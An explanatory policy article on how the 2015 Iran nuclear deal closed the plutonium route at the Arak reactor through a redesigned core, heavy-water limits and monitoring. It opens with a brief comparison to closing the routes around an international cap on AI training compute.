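# Closing the plutonium route at Arak, and closing the routes around a cap on AI training compute

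## Two routes to bomb material and the deal that limited both

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) is an agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran concluded it in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, many of them for 10 or 15 years, and the other parties agreed to lift the sanctions they had imposed over it. The best-known limits concern uranium and the centrifuges that enrich it. Others concern plutonium, especially an unfinished reactor near the city of Arak that could have produced it.

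A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, whose atoms split when neutrons strike them, releasing more neutrons. A state that wants a bomb can use either highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of uranium-235. That share is usually 3 to 5 percent in fuel for power reactors and about 90 percent in weapon-grade uranium. Highly enriched uranium is usually defined as 20 percent or more. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it chemically. The two routes share little equipment beyond the mines, and closing the centrifuge halls would not stop the reactor from making plutonium. The White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, the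 US government's public case for the agreement, lists four pathways: two through uranium, one through the Arak reactor and one through secret facilities.

### From uranium fuel to separated plutonium

The plutonium route can start with natural uranium, which the operator presses into pellets of uranium dioxide and seals in metal tubes. Natural uranium contains so little uranium-235 that a chain reaction is hard to sustain. Neutrons leave a splitting atom too fast to split the next one efficiently, so the reactor needs a moderator, a substance that slows them down. Ordinary water slows neutrons well but absorbs too many for natural uranium to work as fuel. Heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, absorbs very few (Iran Watch, *Iran’s IR-40 Reactor*). A state with heavy water can therefore run a reactor without centrifuges to enrich the uranium.

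When the reactor is running, some uranium-238 atoms capture a neutron and become uranium-239, which soon decays into plutonium-239. All uranium-fuelled reactors make some plutonium this way. *A Win-Win Solution for Iran's Arak Reactor*, a 2014 analysis by Ahmad, von Hippel and colleagues, physicists at Princeton University, explains why natural uranium fuel produces so much. It contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and the uranium-238 absorbs nearly all the neutrons not needed to sustain the chain reaction. In fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, the ratio is about four to one, and far less plutonium forms.

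The length of irradiation also matters. Plutonium-239 that stays in the reactor can capture another neutron and become plutonium-240, which weapon designers do not want. The US defines weapon-grade plutonium as containing less than 7 percent plutonium-240, so an operator who wants weapon-grade material removes the fuel early. If fuel had stayed in the Arak reactor for three and a half years, which Ahmad and colleagues took as the normal cycle, its plutonium would have been 21 percent plutonium-240. That plutonium would still have been usable in a weapon, since the US Department of Energy, which they cite, judged that even a first-generation design could reliably yield one or a few kilotons with such material.

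Spent fuel is intensely radioactive when it leaves the reactor, and it goes into a pool of water to cool. Its plutonium is still mixed with leftover uranium and the products of fission. To extract the plutonium, operators dissolve the fuel and separate it chemically, using remote-controlled equipment behind heavy shielding. This process is called reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, assumes that a state with a working reprocessing plant would need one to three months to separate enough plutonium for a weapon. It sets that amount, the "significant quantity", at 8 kg.

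### Heavy-water reactors in other weapons programmes

Negotiators also had to consider that other states had already taken this route. India's CIRUS reactor had a power of 40 megawatts of heat (MWth), the same as the design for Arak. India counted it as a research reactor, but by the Princeton physicists' account it made on average about one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from 1963 to 2010, so a research label can't be taken at face value. France supplied Israel's reactor at Dimona, which started in 1963 with a rating of 26 MWth. Outside analysts believe that Israel later raised it to at least 70 MWth. Pakistan started a reactor of 40 to 50 MWth at Khushab in 1998, and by 2014 it had built two more and was building a fourth.

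Algeria's case ended differently. In 1991 the United States discovered that China was building a heavy-water reactor there, and feared it would be a 50 MWth reactor that ran on natural uranium and made more than 10 kg of plutonium a year. China said the reactor would produce 15 MWth and use fuel enriched to 3 percent, which lowered the American estimate to slightly less than 1 kg a year. The crisis ended once the reactor was also subject to IAEA inspection. All of these reactors used heavy water as the moderator, so the concern must be the combination of heavy water, natural uranium, and high power.

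Iran's Russian-built power station at Bushehr has a much larger reactor, which holds far more plutonium than Arak ever would have. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that one annual load of its fuel, taken out after several months, would contain about 50 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. Bushehr caused less alarm because Russia supplies the fuel and had agreed to take it back, and the IAEA was inspecting the plant every quarter. Samore (2015), in *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide to the agreement from Harvard's Belfer Center, expected any diversion there to be detected quickly. At Arak, Iran would have made the fuel itself and kept it. Heavy-water reactors can also take new fuel without shutting down, so an operator can remove lightly irradiated fuel with fewer outward signs.

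### Arak before 2015

Iranian officials told the IAEA in July 2003 that the Arak project began after they looked abroad for a reactor to replace the old Tehran Research Reactor, which the United States had supplied in the 1960s, and found no seller. They said they had concluded that only a heavy-water reactor would do, because Iran could produce the uranium dioxide and zirconium for its fuel at home. They said the reactor was for research and for producing radioisotopes for medicine and industry.

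Media reports revealed a heavy-water plant at Arak in August 2002, and Iran confirmed it in February 2003. Iran first told the IAEA about the reactor, the 40 MWth IR-40, in a letter of 5 May 2003, according to the agency's June 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. Iran broke no rule by not declaring the plant earlier, because the standard safeguards agreement does not require states to declare heavy-water production.

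Other omissions were harder to excuse. A reactor for making isotopes needs hot cells, which are shielded chambers where staff handle radioactive material with mechanical arms. Hot cells can also be used to separate plutonium. The drawings that inspectors saw in July 2003 showed no hot cells, yet according to press reports Iran was trying to buy the manipulators and leaded windows for them abroad. In October Iran acknowledged that it had planned two. It also admitted that between 1988 and 1992 its scientists had irradiated about 7 kg of uranium dioxide in the Tehran reactor and processed 3 kg of it to extract plutonium, without reporting any of this. The quantity of plutonium was tiny, but Iranian chemists had practised the last step of the route. The IAEA's follow-up report of November, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), found no evidence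 so far of a link to a weapons programme, but it also found that Iran had concealed many aspects of its nuclear work.

Iran did need isotopes. It imported molybdenum-99, which hospitals use for diagnosis, from Russia, and much of each shipment decayed on the way. Its choice of reactor is harder to defend. Ahmad and colleagues count nine isotope-producing reactors between 10 and 30 MWth that countries had begun building since 1980, of which all but the Algerian one use ordinary water. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Arak Heavy Water Reactor*, a fact sheet from the time of the negotiations, found it unclear why Iran stuck with heavy water after it had learned to enrich uranium. A natural-uranium design made sense in the 1980s, when Iran had no enrichment and no willing supplier, and by the 2010s the project had become a matter of national pride. This doesn't prove that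 Iran meant to use Arak to make bombs, but the reactor would have given it the option whatever the original motive.

In August 2005, France, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed a long-term agreement to end the project. According to Dawn's *EU’s proposals*, Iran would stop building the reactor and keep to light-water reactors, which use ordinary water, and would receive help securing fuel. The offer also included help obtaining a light-water research reactor. Iran called the proposal an "insult on the Iranian nation", as the Acronym Institute's *E3 Proposal to Iran, August 5, 2005* (2005) records. The UN Security Council then demanded, in Resolution 1737 of 2006, that Iran halt its heavy-water work. Iran continued the work and opened the heavy-water plant the same year, according to *Iran’s Arak Heavy Water Reactors* (Ghoshal, 2018).

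By 2013 Iran planned to start the reactor early in 2014. The vessel was in place and connected to its piping, but the control room, the refuelling machine and the cooling pumps were still missing. Under the interim accord of November 2013, the Joint Plan of Action, Iran agreed for an initial six months not to start the reactor, bring fuel or heavy water to the site, make or test more fuel for it, or install the remaining parts. It also agreed not to separate plutonium or build a plant that could. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, saw no point in scrapping the reactor, but he left room for a settlement by saying that Iran could change the design so that it made less plutonium.

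### The 2015 deal

The JCPOA limited Iran to 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium at its Natanz plant for 10 years. For 15 years, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to that level. Negotiators measured such limits by breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough material for one weapon once it decided to. Samore puts Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and roughly a year under it.

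If Iran had accepted all these uranium limits and finished Arak as designed, the reactor would have made about 10 kg of plutonium a year, by the James Martin Center's estimate. That is more than one significant quantity, and the uranium limits would not have prevented it, because natural uranium fuel needs no enrichment. In a scenario by Ahmad and colleagues, the spent fuel in the cooling pool contains 27 kg of plutonium after three rounds of refuelling, and the core contains up to 20 kg more. The IAEA assumes that a state with such a pool and a working reprocessing plant needs one to three months to produce its first weapon's worth of material, compared with the year Iran would have needed on the uranium route under the centrifuge limits.

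The plutonium route required a reprocessing plant. Nobody had found one in Iran, and the Princeton physicists treat a small secret one as a theoretical possibility. Inspectors would also have been watching the spent fuel pool. In 2015 the centrifuges were plainly the quicker way to a bomb, and Arak mattered mainly for what it would have become while the uranium limits were supposed to be in force.

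The parties closed the plutonium route with four measures. Iran was to rebuild the Arak reactor to a design that makes little plutonium, limit its heavy water, send the reactor's spent fuel abroad, and refrain from reprocessing. Samore judged that together these measures "essentially close that pathway for the foreseeable future". He rated the uranium limits less robust because Iran kept a working enrichment industry that it could expand after 10 years. The opponents whose demands he lists wanted fewer centrifuges, longer time limits and tougher inspections, but asked for no change specific to Arak.

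Two bodies oversaw the limits. The IAEA monitored them on the ground and reported to its board and to the UN Security Council, which had endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Rauf, in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, puts the agency's estimated cost for this monitoring and related inspections at €9.2 million a year. The Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the deal, reviewed the new reactor's design, approved Iran's nuclear purchases and certain exceptions to the limits, and heard complaints.

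The full text, available from the United States Institute of Peace as *The Final Deal* (2015), sets a timetable for those complaints. The Joint Commission had 15 days to settle a dispute. The dispute then went to foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once for another 15 days, and the Commission had up to 5 more to consider the board's opinion. A party that was still dissatisfied and considered the breach significant could go to the Security Council, which would vote on a resolution to *continue* lifting sanctions. If the resolution didn't pass within 30 days, the old UN sanctions came back. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Without extensions, the whole process took 65 days, much less than a breakout time of a year.

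Most of the commitments had an end date. The limit on centrifuge numbers ran for 10 years, and the bans on reprocessing and on further heavy-water reactors ran for 15. The IAEA was to monitor centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25. Iran had to send away Arak's spent fuel for as long as the rebuilt reactor lasted. Sanctions relief began only after the IAEA had verified Iran's initial steps, which it did on 16 January 2016.

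States that tried to limit artificial intelligence by agreement would face a similar problem. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute. A compute cap is an agreed ceiling on the training compute of any one model. Like a limit on centrifuges, it restricts the main route to a dangerous capability, but there are ways around it. Better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same compute, a developer can spread a large run over many small sites, and existing models can be trained further with much less compute. The question is whether an agreement could close those routes, as the JCPOA's parties set out to close the one through Arak, and what it could do about any that it cannot close.

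## Redesigning the Arak reactor to make less plutonium

Under the first of the four measures, Iran agreed to replace the large natural-uranium core it had planned for the Arak reactor with a smaller core using enriched fuel. The reactor would still use heavy water and would keep the same building and much of the same equipment. An outline of the new core appears at the end of *Annex I*, the deal's list of nuclear commitments, published by the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service.

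Iran never released the full plans of the original reactor. Willig, Futsaether and Kippe (2012), in *Converting the Iranian Heavy Water Reactor IR-40 to a More Proliferation-Resistant Reactor*, built a detailed computer model of it from descriptions in Iranian publications, and several other groups have based studies on that model. Most figures for the original design therefore come from a reconstruction.

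| | Original design (IR-40) | Redesign agreed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat output | 40 MWth | at most 20 MWth |
| Fuel | natural uranium (0.7% uranium-235) | uranium enriched to at most 3.67% |
| Uranium dioxide in a full core | about 10 tonnes | about 350 kg |
| Fuel assemblies | 150 | about 78 |
| Core height | 3.4 m | 1.1 m |
| Core diameter | 3.2 to 3.4 m | 2.4 m |
| Moderator and coolant | heavy water | heavy water, 60 to 70 tonnes |
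| Plutonium output | 6 to 11 kg a year, depending on the estimate | about 1.1 kg per core load |

### Why the new core makes less plutonium

A core with less uranium-238 makes less plutonium. Fuel enriched to 3.67 percent uranium-235 has about 26 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, compared with about 140 in natural uranium. A reactor needs roughly the same number of fissions to produce a given amount of heat with either fuel. With enriched fuel, the core has far fewer uranium-238 atoms to absorb spare neutrons, so more of those neutrons leave the fuel without making plutonium.

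The redesign cuts the uranium-238 in the core from about 8.6 tonnes to about 300 kg. Plutonium output falls by a much smaller fraction, because the smaller core produces much more heat per kilogram of fuel. Kemp (2015), in *Two Methods for Converting a Heavy-Water Research Reactor to Use Low-Enriched-Uranium Fuel*, calculated that the original core would produce 4.6 kilowatts per kilogram of uranium. The redesigned core would produce 20 MWth from about 310 kg of uranium, or roughly 65 kilowatts per kilogram.

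Running a reactor at 20 MWth instead of 40 MWth also roughly halves its plutonium output if the fuel is the same. Each fission releases about the same energy and a similar number of neutrons, so halving the power leaves about half as many neutrons for uranium-238 to absorb.

The redesign also affects the quality of the plutonium by raising the fuel's burn-up, which is the energy each kilogram releases before it leaves the reactor. A core load in the redesign runs for about 250 days and consumes about 60 percent of its uranium-235, giving a burn-up of about 16 megawatt-days per kilogram of uranium. Natural uranium fuel in the old core would have reached about 5 over the three-and-a-half-year cycle that the Princeton physicists assumed. In the new core, the plutonium-239 that forms early is therefore exposed to intense neutron radiation for months, so some of it splits and some turns into plutonium-240.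 By the end of the cycle, only about 78 percent of the plutonium is plutonium-239.

That percentage is about the same as for the old design on its normal cycle, which would have ended with 21 percent plutonium-240. The redesign takes away the option of stopping early. Christensen, Huber and colleagues (2014), in *Antineutrino monitoring for the Iranian heavy water reactor*, worked from the Norwegian model and estimated that the old core would have held 8 kg of plutonium after 270 days of running, with plutonium-239 still at 93 percent. The old reactor would have made a full significant quantity just as its plutonium fell to the lower limit of weapon grade. After a similar time the new core holds about 1.1 kg at 78 percent, and an operator who removed the fuel sooner to get purer plutonium would get even less of it.

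How much the impurity matters is disputed. *Plutonium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the deal, says a weapon could be made from such material but would need a relatively sophisticated design. The US Department of Energy thought a first-generation design would be enough. Christensen and colleagues point out that 93 percent is not a sharp boundary. If the Department of Energy is right, the redesign protects more by reducing the quantity of plutonium than by lowering its quality.

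### From 850 grams to seven years

According to the attachment to the annex, the redesigned reactor's core contains about 850 g of plutonium-239 at the end of a cycle, which is about 78 percent of all the plutonium in it. Dividing 850 g by 0.78 gives a total of about 1.1 kg of plutonium per core load. A significant quantity is 8 kg, so Iran would need the plutonium from a little over seven core loads. At one load a year, that would take about seven years, compared with about one year for the original reactor.

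One load a year is a fairly light schedule, because a cycle lasts only 250 days. If the reactor ran for 300 days a year, as the Princeton physicists assumed for the original, it would make about 1.3 kg of plutonium a year and reach 8 kg in about six years. If it ran continuously, it would get there in about five. Hickey (2021), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives 1.2 kg a year, which fits a schedule of between 250 and 300 days of operation a year. These periods all assume that the spent fuel stays in Iran, but Iran separately committed under the deal to send it abroad.

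Published estimates for the original design differ much more. The Belfer Center's chapter gives 6 to 8 kg a year. *A Conversion Proposal for Iran's IR-40 Reactor with Reduced Plutonium Production* (Ahmad and Glaser, 2015) gives 7 to 9 kg. Salehi, Iran's atomic energy chief, spoke of 9 to 10 kg, according to Reuters' *Iran says it is redesigning Arak reactor to cut plutonium capacity* (2014). Hickey gives 11 kg.

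The reactor had never run, so all these figures are calculated, and two assumptions can account for most of the spread. The first is how long the fuel stays in. Fresh fuel gains plutonium fastest, because older fuel burns part of what it has already made. The Norwegian model's 8 kg after 270 days is about 30 g a day, while the Princeton scenario's 27 kg from a full core over some 1,050 days of running is about 26 g a day. The second is how many days a year the reactor runs. At 30 g a day all year, it would make 11 kg. At 26 g a day, it would make a little under 8 kg in 300 days, or 6 kg in 235 days. An analyst worried about a dash for a bomb would reasonably assume short irradiation and constant running, while someone describing normal research use would assume longer irradiation and fewer running days.

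Estimates of how long the original reactor would have taken to make its first 8 kg of plutonium range from about nine to sixteen months. This disagreement hardly affects the case for the redesign, which cuts annual output to between a fifth and a tenth of what it would have been.

### The studies behind the redesign

According to Kemp, a Norwegian group, Willig and colleagues, was the first to study converting the Arak reactor. They kept the power at 40 MWth and heavy water as the moderator, but changed the fuel to uranium enriched to about 3 percent. Christensen and colleagues report that this change alone would cut plutonium production from 10 kg to 3.9 kg a year. That is still enough for a weapon about every two years. The Norwegian group also considered replacing the heavy water with ordinary water, but concluded that this could make the reactor less safe. They thought their conversion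 could also help limit Iran's enrichment. If Iran justified enrichment by the need to fuel Arak, the reactor's small fuel requirement could serve as a natural cap on how much it enriched.

Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a practical problem with the Norwegian core. It used only 60 of the 150 fuel tubes, so each tube had to shed two and a half times as much heat, and the coolant would have to flow two and a half times as fast. He calculated that the pumps would need more than six times the power planned for them in the original reactor. Keeping the compact core but lowering the reactor's power to 16 MWth or less would solve this. The power limit that negotiators wanted in order to reduce plutonium production therefore also let Iran keep most of its pumps and pipes.

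Ahmad and colleagues combined both changes in their 2014 article. They modelled smaller cores at 10 and 20 MWth, with uranium fuel enriched to either 5 or 19.75 percent, and every version made less than 1 kg of plutonium a year. At 20 MWth and 5 percent enrichment, Arak would make no more plutonium than a light-water reactor of the same power running on 19.75 percent fuel, which makes about 0.7 kg a year. The six powers were still asking Iran to replace Arak with a light-water reactor, but converting Arak would limit plutonium production at least as well.

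The Princeton group leaned towards the 5 percent fuel, although 19.75 percent fuel would leave even less plutonium. Using the more enriched fuel would give Iran a civilian reason to make uranium much closer to weapon grade, which would make the uranium route easier. The group also calculated that about 1,300 of Iran's first-generation centrifuges could supply a 20 MWth reactor with 5 percent fuel, so Iran couldn't use Arak to justify a large enrichment industry. The JCPOA later allowed Iran 5,060 of these centrifuges.

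Their version needed few changes inside the reactor. Iran would dilute the uranium in aluminium, and each piece of fuel would contain the same amount of uranium-235 as before but without most of the uranium-238. Iran already made this type of fuel for its Tehran reactor. Operators elsewhere had changed the fuel enrichment of 20 research reactors between 2001 and 2010, though they were lowering it from weapon grade. Ahmad and Glaser developed the idea further in 2015 and argued that changing only the fuel's composition would keep the conversion quick and cheap.

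Ahmad and colleagues also had a diplomatic precedent in Es-Salam, the Algerian reactor that alarmed the United States in 1991. The American estimate of its plutonium output fell from 10 to 13 kg a year to slightly less than 1 kg, for two reasons. The reactor's power was 15 MWth instead of 50, which alone would lower the estimate to 3 to 4 kg, and its 3 percent enriched fuel accounts for the rest of the drop. Lower power and enriched fuel each cut the estimate by about two-thirds or more, in line with the Norwegian model's results for Arak. The precedent is imperfect, because the Chinese design already had both features and nobody had to remove a core that was already in place. But it showed that the United States could accept a heavy-water reactor under IAEA inspection if its power and fuel were suitable.

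Iran at first rejected conversion, saying it had committed to the design and could no longer change it. Kemp wrote his study for the negotiations to answer this objection. He showed two ways of using 5 percent fuel without changing the hardware: using the thinned-out fuel, or mixing a little ordinary water into the heavy water to absorb the surplus neutrons. Combining them would cut the production of weapon-grade plutonium to about 19 percent of the original rate at the same power.

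Kemp also had a tactical reason for looking at conversion methods that work both before and after start-up. Running a reactor makes its core radioactive and hard to alter, so Iran could have started the reactor early and then declared any conversion impossible. If conversion remained possible after start-up, Iran would have gained nothing by hurrying.

By June 2014 Salehi was telling Iranian state media that his organisation was "busy redesigning" the reactor to make less than 1 kg of plutonium a year. According to Hickey, Iran itself proposed the core design in the final deal. The design needs a new, much smaller core as well as different fuel, which is enriched to 3.67 percent to match the general limit on Iranian enrichment. Fuel at 3.67 percent contains more uranium-238 than fuel at 5 percent, which helps to explain why the agreed design makes slightly more than 1 kg of plutonium a year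 and the Princeton designs make slightly less.

### Why Iran could accept a smaller reactor

Iranian officials had called Arak a national scientific achievement, and halving its power would not necessarily make it half as useful for research. A research reactor's users need neutrons and discard the heat. They care about the neutron flux, which is the number of neutrons that pass through a given area each second where they place their samples.

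A natural-uranium core has few spare neutrons, so its designers have to compensate with high power, which requires a larger core and more fuel. Enriched fuel leaves more neutrons to spare, and a compact core concentrates them. The new core at Arak has about a sixth of the old one's volume and half its power, so it releases about three times as much heat per litre. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that a core using fuel enriched to 5 percent could supply as many neutrons for research and isotope production at 10 MWth as the original could at 40 MWth.

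The agreed design is for a useful modern research reactor, with one central channel for testing materials and fuel, twelve irradiation channels inside the core and another twelve around its edge. The original reportedly had eight. The attachment sets the peak flux of slow neutrons at about 300 trillion per square centimetre per second, with more than 200 trillion in the central channel.

The same holds for producing medical isotopes. Suppliers measure molybdenum-99 in six-day curies, which count only the radioactivity left after six days of decay. Iran was importing 100 six-day curies a week from Russia, and the Princeton group estimated that a single stack of uranium targets in the reactor's central channel could yield 1,800. Kemp's conversion methods would reduce the neutron flux somewhat, but he says enriched targets would more than make up for the loss. Iran had no enriched uranium for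 targets when it designed the original reactor, so it had planned to use natural uranium for them too.

Iran's later behaviour is better evidence than any of these calculations. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law that called for a return to the old design. By August 2021 the atomic energy organisation had not acted on it, and its spokesman, Behrouz Kamalvandi, said that Iranian experts considered the redesigned reactor "more efficient for research" and wanted to complete it. Hickey takes this as a sign that the redesign served Iran's own interest. Iran was breaking its uranium limits at the time, so it wasn't holding back at Arak out of general respect for the deal. It may have preferred uranium as an easier way to apply pressure, but even so it had little reason to want the old reactor back.

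### What the deal required

The annex limits the rebuilt reactor to 20 MWth and requires a design that minimises plutonium production and makes no weapon-grade plutonium "in normal operation". The parties fixed these requirements but allowed the other figures to change as engineers worked out the final design. Unlike most of the deal's limits, the paragraphs on the redesign set no end date, since Iran was agreeing to change the reactor itself.

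Iran promised to stop building to the original design and to remove the existing calandria, the reactor vessel that holds the fuel channels. It could keep the calandria in Iran but had to fill the openings with concrete so that the IAEA could verify that nobody could use it again. This method is crude, but it suits the purpose because inspectors need only examine the filled vessel closely once and then check it briefly from time to time. If Iran had only promised to leave the calandria in storage, they would have had to keep checking on it for years.

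The deal also restricted the reactor's fuel supply. Iran would stop making and testing natural uranium pellets, rods and assemblies for the old reactor. The IAEA would continuously monitor the existing ones until the new reactor started up, and Iran would then convert them chemically or exchange them for an equal amount of natural uranium. Iran also had to modify its fuel production line, and its fuel plant could make only assemblies for light-water reactors and reloads for the new Arak core. Iran and its partners would make the first core load outside the country. The partners would then help Iran learn to make and license its own reloads, but destructive tests of the fuel would take place abroad. The Joint Commission had to approve the fuel design.

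Iran was to own the reactor and manage the project, and a Working Group of the other parties would help with the design and construction. The Joint Commission would aim to review the final design within three months of receiving it, and if it took longer, Iran could start the dispute procedure. The IAEA would then check that the reactor Iran built matched the approved design. This arrangement gave foreign engineers a close view of the reactor for years, which would have been hard to achieve through an inspection clause. It also let Iranian officials present the project as a modernisation under their own control.

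The redesign also made Iran dependent on its partners. The powers undertook to support purchases of equipment "consistent with their national laws" and to explore funding, but they guaranteed neither. To give Iran more certainty, the annex called for a separate official document on the project before sanctions relief began. Iran's foreign minister and his counterparts signed it on 13, 17 and 18 November 2015, according to Reuters' *World powers to help Iran redesign reactor as part of nuclear deal* (2015). *Arak Nuclear Complex*, a page that the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative stopped updating in April 2026, still listed the rebuild as under way.

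### Could Iran have put natural uranium back in?

Heavy water works as a moderator with natural uranium as well as enriched fuel. If the redesigned reactor still contained heavy water, Iran might therefore be able to reverse the change by replacing the enriched fuel with natural uranium and raising the power. In June 2014 Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group wrote that the major powers and Israel still feared such a reversal, together with a new reprocessing plant, which he called a "lengthy but hard-to-stop process".

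Ahmad and colleagues examined how Iran could reverse their version of the redesign, which is the easier one to reverse because it keeps the original vessel. Iran would have to make about 2,700 natural uranium fuel rods, swap them for the enriched fuel and run the reactor at 40 MWth for nine months without a break. It would then need more months to separate the plutonium, even if it had already built a secret reprocessing plant. They put the total at a year or more. IAEA inspectors would quickly notice the change of fuel, and they would notice the rod production even earlier unless Iran also had a secret fuel plant.

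A year is also the breakout time that negotiators wanted for the uranium route. A government that wanted a weapon quickly had no reason to choose Arak, because by one estimate Iran's centrifuges in 2014 could have made enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon in well under six months. The Princeton group cites this estimate from the Institute for Science and International Security.

The core in the final deal is harder to convert back to natural uranium. David Albright, who heads that institute, told Reuters during the talks that the key issue was whether Iran would accept a core sized for enriched fuel, because it could not then return to natural uranium "so easily". Natural uranium needs a large core with plenty of heavy water between the assemblies. The old fuel was 3.4 m long, in assemblies 26.5 cm apart, while the new core is 1.1 m high, with assemblies about 11 cm apart. To go back,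 Iran would have to build another vessel as well as another set of fuel. The Belfer Center's chapter estimates that making and installing a new core would take 1.5 to 2.5 years and be highly visible.

Kamalvandi, an Iranian official, gave a similar figure in November 2015. He said Iran could go back to the old core in less than two years because it had "all the blueprints and materials", according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. He was defending the deal at the time and may have made the return sound easier than it was. After restoring the old core, Iran would still have had to run the reactor for months and then separate the plutonium, which his figure doesn't include.

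A less conspicuous method would be to leave the enriched core in place and put natural uranium in the irradiation channels, where spare neutrons would turn some of it into plutonium. The new core has more channels and more neutrons to spare, which makes it good for research but also helps with this method. According to the Belfer Center's chapter, the gain would probably be modest and easy for inspectors to detect. Ahmad and colleagues note that light-water research reactors need the same check, so a light-water replacement for Arak would not have avoided the problem.

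All of this depends on inspectors having access. Christensen and colleagues proposed a check that would still work after a gap in access. Reactors emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost any shielding, and their energies shift as plutonium builds up in the fuel. A detector in a shipping container outside the building could reveal a complete undeclared refuelling of the original reactor within about seven days of renewed operation, at 90 percent confidence. It could tell natural uranium from fuel enriched to 3 percent in about 160 days, well short of the nine months Iran would need. These results come from simulations. The researchers say the detectors still needed work before anyone could rely on them above ground. The annex does not mention such detectors.

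Early detection would also leave the other parties with a difficult choice. Before the reactor starts, another state could bomb it without much risk of contamination. According to the Belfer Center's chapter, an attack would probably do more environmental damage once the reactor has run. A year's warning is therefore most useful if diplomats can use it. Vaez's phrase "hard-to-stop" is fair for a reactor that is already running.

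Kemp's idea of adding ordinary water would have created another obstacle, because Iran would have had to drain the reactor and refill it with fresh heavy water before it could run on natural uranium. The parties didn't adopt the idea, and the agreed design specifies heavy water of about 99.8 percent purity. By 2021 Kamalvandi was saying that a reactor of the original type would have "to start from scratch in another location". Such a reactor would need its own supply of heavy water, which Iran had a plant next to Arak to make.

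## The limit on heavy water

The JCPOA limited Iran's heavy water, which is not radioactive and contains no uranium or plutonium, because a natural-uranium reactor of the Arak type can't run without it. To run a second such reactor in secret, Iran could have made the fuel from its own uranium, but it would also have needed tens of tonnes of heavy water. The redesigned core at Arak takes 60 to 70 tonnes, and a copy of the larger original would presumably take more. If Iran kept only what its declared reactor and laboratories needed, it would have none for a hidden reactor. The State Department (2016) told reporters that the limit was meant to stop Iran from stockpiling heavy water for covert use.

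### What Iran agreed to

Under the annex published by the EEAS, Iran may keep enough heavy water for the rebuilt Arak reactor, medical research, the production of deuterium compounds and a "zero power" reactor for physics experiments, plus contingency stocks. The annex sets these needs at 130 tonnes before the rebuilt reactor starts up and 90 tonnes afterwards, including the water inside the reactor. Both figures are for nuclear-grade heavy water or its equivalent at other concentrations, so Iran could not avoid the limits by storing a weaker grade. For 15 years, Iran must offer any excess for export at international prices and deliver it to the buyer.

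Iran also has to tell the IAEA how much heavy water it holds and produces, and let inspectors check both, including by visiting the production plant. The Belfer Center's chapter, *Plutonium*, treats this monitoring as indefinite. Iran could also have imported heavy water, but it would have needed the Joint Commission's approval for any import above 0.2 tonnes.

The deal also barred Iran from building any other heavy-water reactor for 15 years, as Rauf notes. A separate paragraph of the annex commits Iran to "relying only on light water" for its future power and research reactors. That paragraph has no end date, but it opens with "Consistent with its plan", so it reads more like a declared intention than a promise. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, conclude that the deal expected Iran to keep to light water after 15 years but did not require it. The export duty would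 have ended with the reactor ban in January 2031, so Iran could then have kept its heavy water and built a reactor to use it. The Belfer Center's chapter estimates that Iran would still have needed several years to build such a reactor and a reprocessing plant.

### A store that keeps filling

The annex does not divide the 130 tonnes among the permitted uses. The new core needed 60 to 70 tonnes, so until the reactor started, Iran could lawfully hold enough heavy water to fill it about twice. During that period the size of the stock was a weak barrier to a second reactor. The inspectors' measurements were a stronger one, because Iran could not have taken tens of tonnes from a monitored store unnoticed. After start-up, the 90-tonne figure would have been much tighter, since it would have left only 20 to 30 tonnes outside the working reactor.

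The deal limited how much heavy water Iran could hold but not how much it could make. The IAEA gives the plant a nominal capacity of 16 tonnes a year, but the agency's stock readings imply that it made about 19 tonnes between mid-February and early November 2016, or roughly 26 tonnes a year. Albright and Stricker (2016), in *Heavy Water Loophole in the Iran Deal*, attribute the difference to a second production line. They believe Iran equipped it by evading sanctions, and cite a shipment of parts that South Korea seized in 2010.

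Iran used up almost none of its heavy water, because a reactor loses only small amounts and Iran's laboratories needed very little. Once the stock reaches the limit, a plant making 20 tonnes a year exceeds it by another 1.7 tonnes each month. Shipping 11 tonnes abroad, as Iran did in November 2016, offsets a little over six months of production at that rate, or about five months at the 2016 rate. Starting the new reactor would have made it harder to stay under the limit, because the allowance would have dropped by 40 tonnes, or two years' output.

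To stay within the limit, Iran could stop the plant, dilute the excess with ordinary water or sell it. Iran wanted to keep producing, and the annex provided for sales. Keeping to the limit therefore depended on finding buyers. Heinonen (2016), an adviser at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, called the market already saturated.

### The stock from 2016 to 2019

Iran entered the deal with far more than 130 tonnes of heavy water. Albright and Stricker estimate that it sent 50 tonnes to Oman around the time the deal took effect, but that figure does not come from the IAEA's reports. The IAEA (2016) confirmed on 16 January that Iran held no more than 130 tonnes. The later figures come from the agency's reports to its board.

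| Date | Stock in Iran (tonnes) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2016 | 130.9 | first excess |
| 24 February 2016 | about 111 | Iran ships out 20 tonnes |
| 9 May 2016 | 116.7 | |
| 25 October 2016 | 130.0 | |
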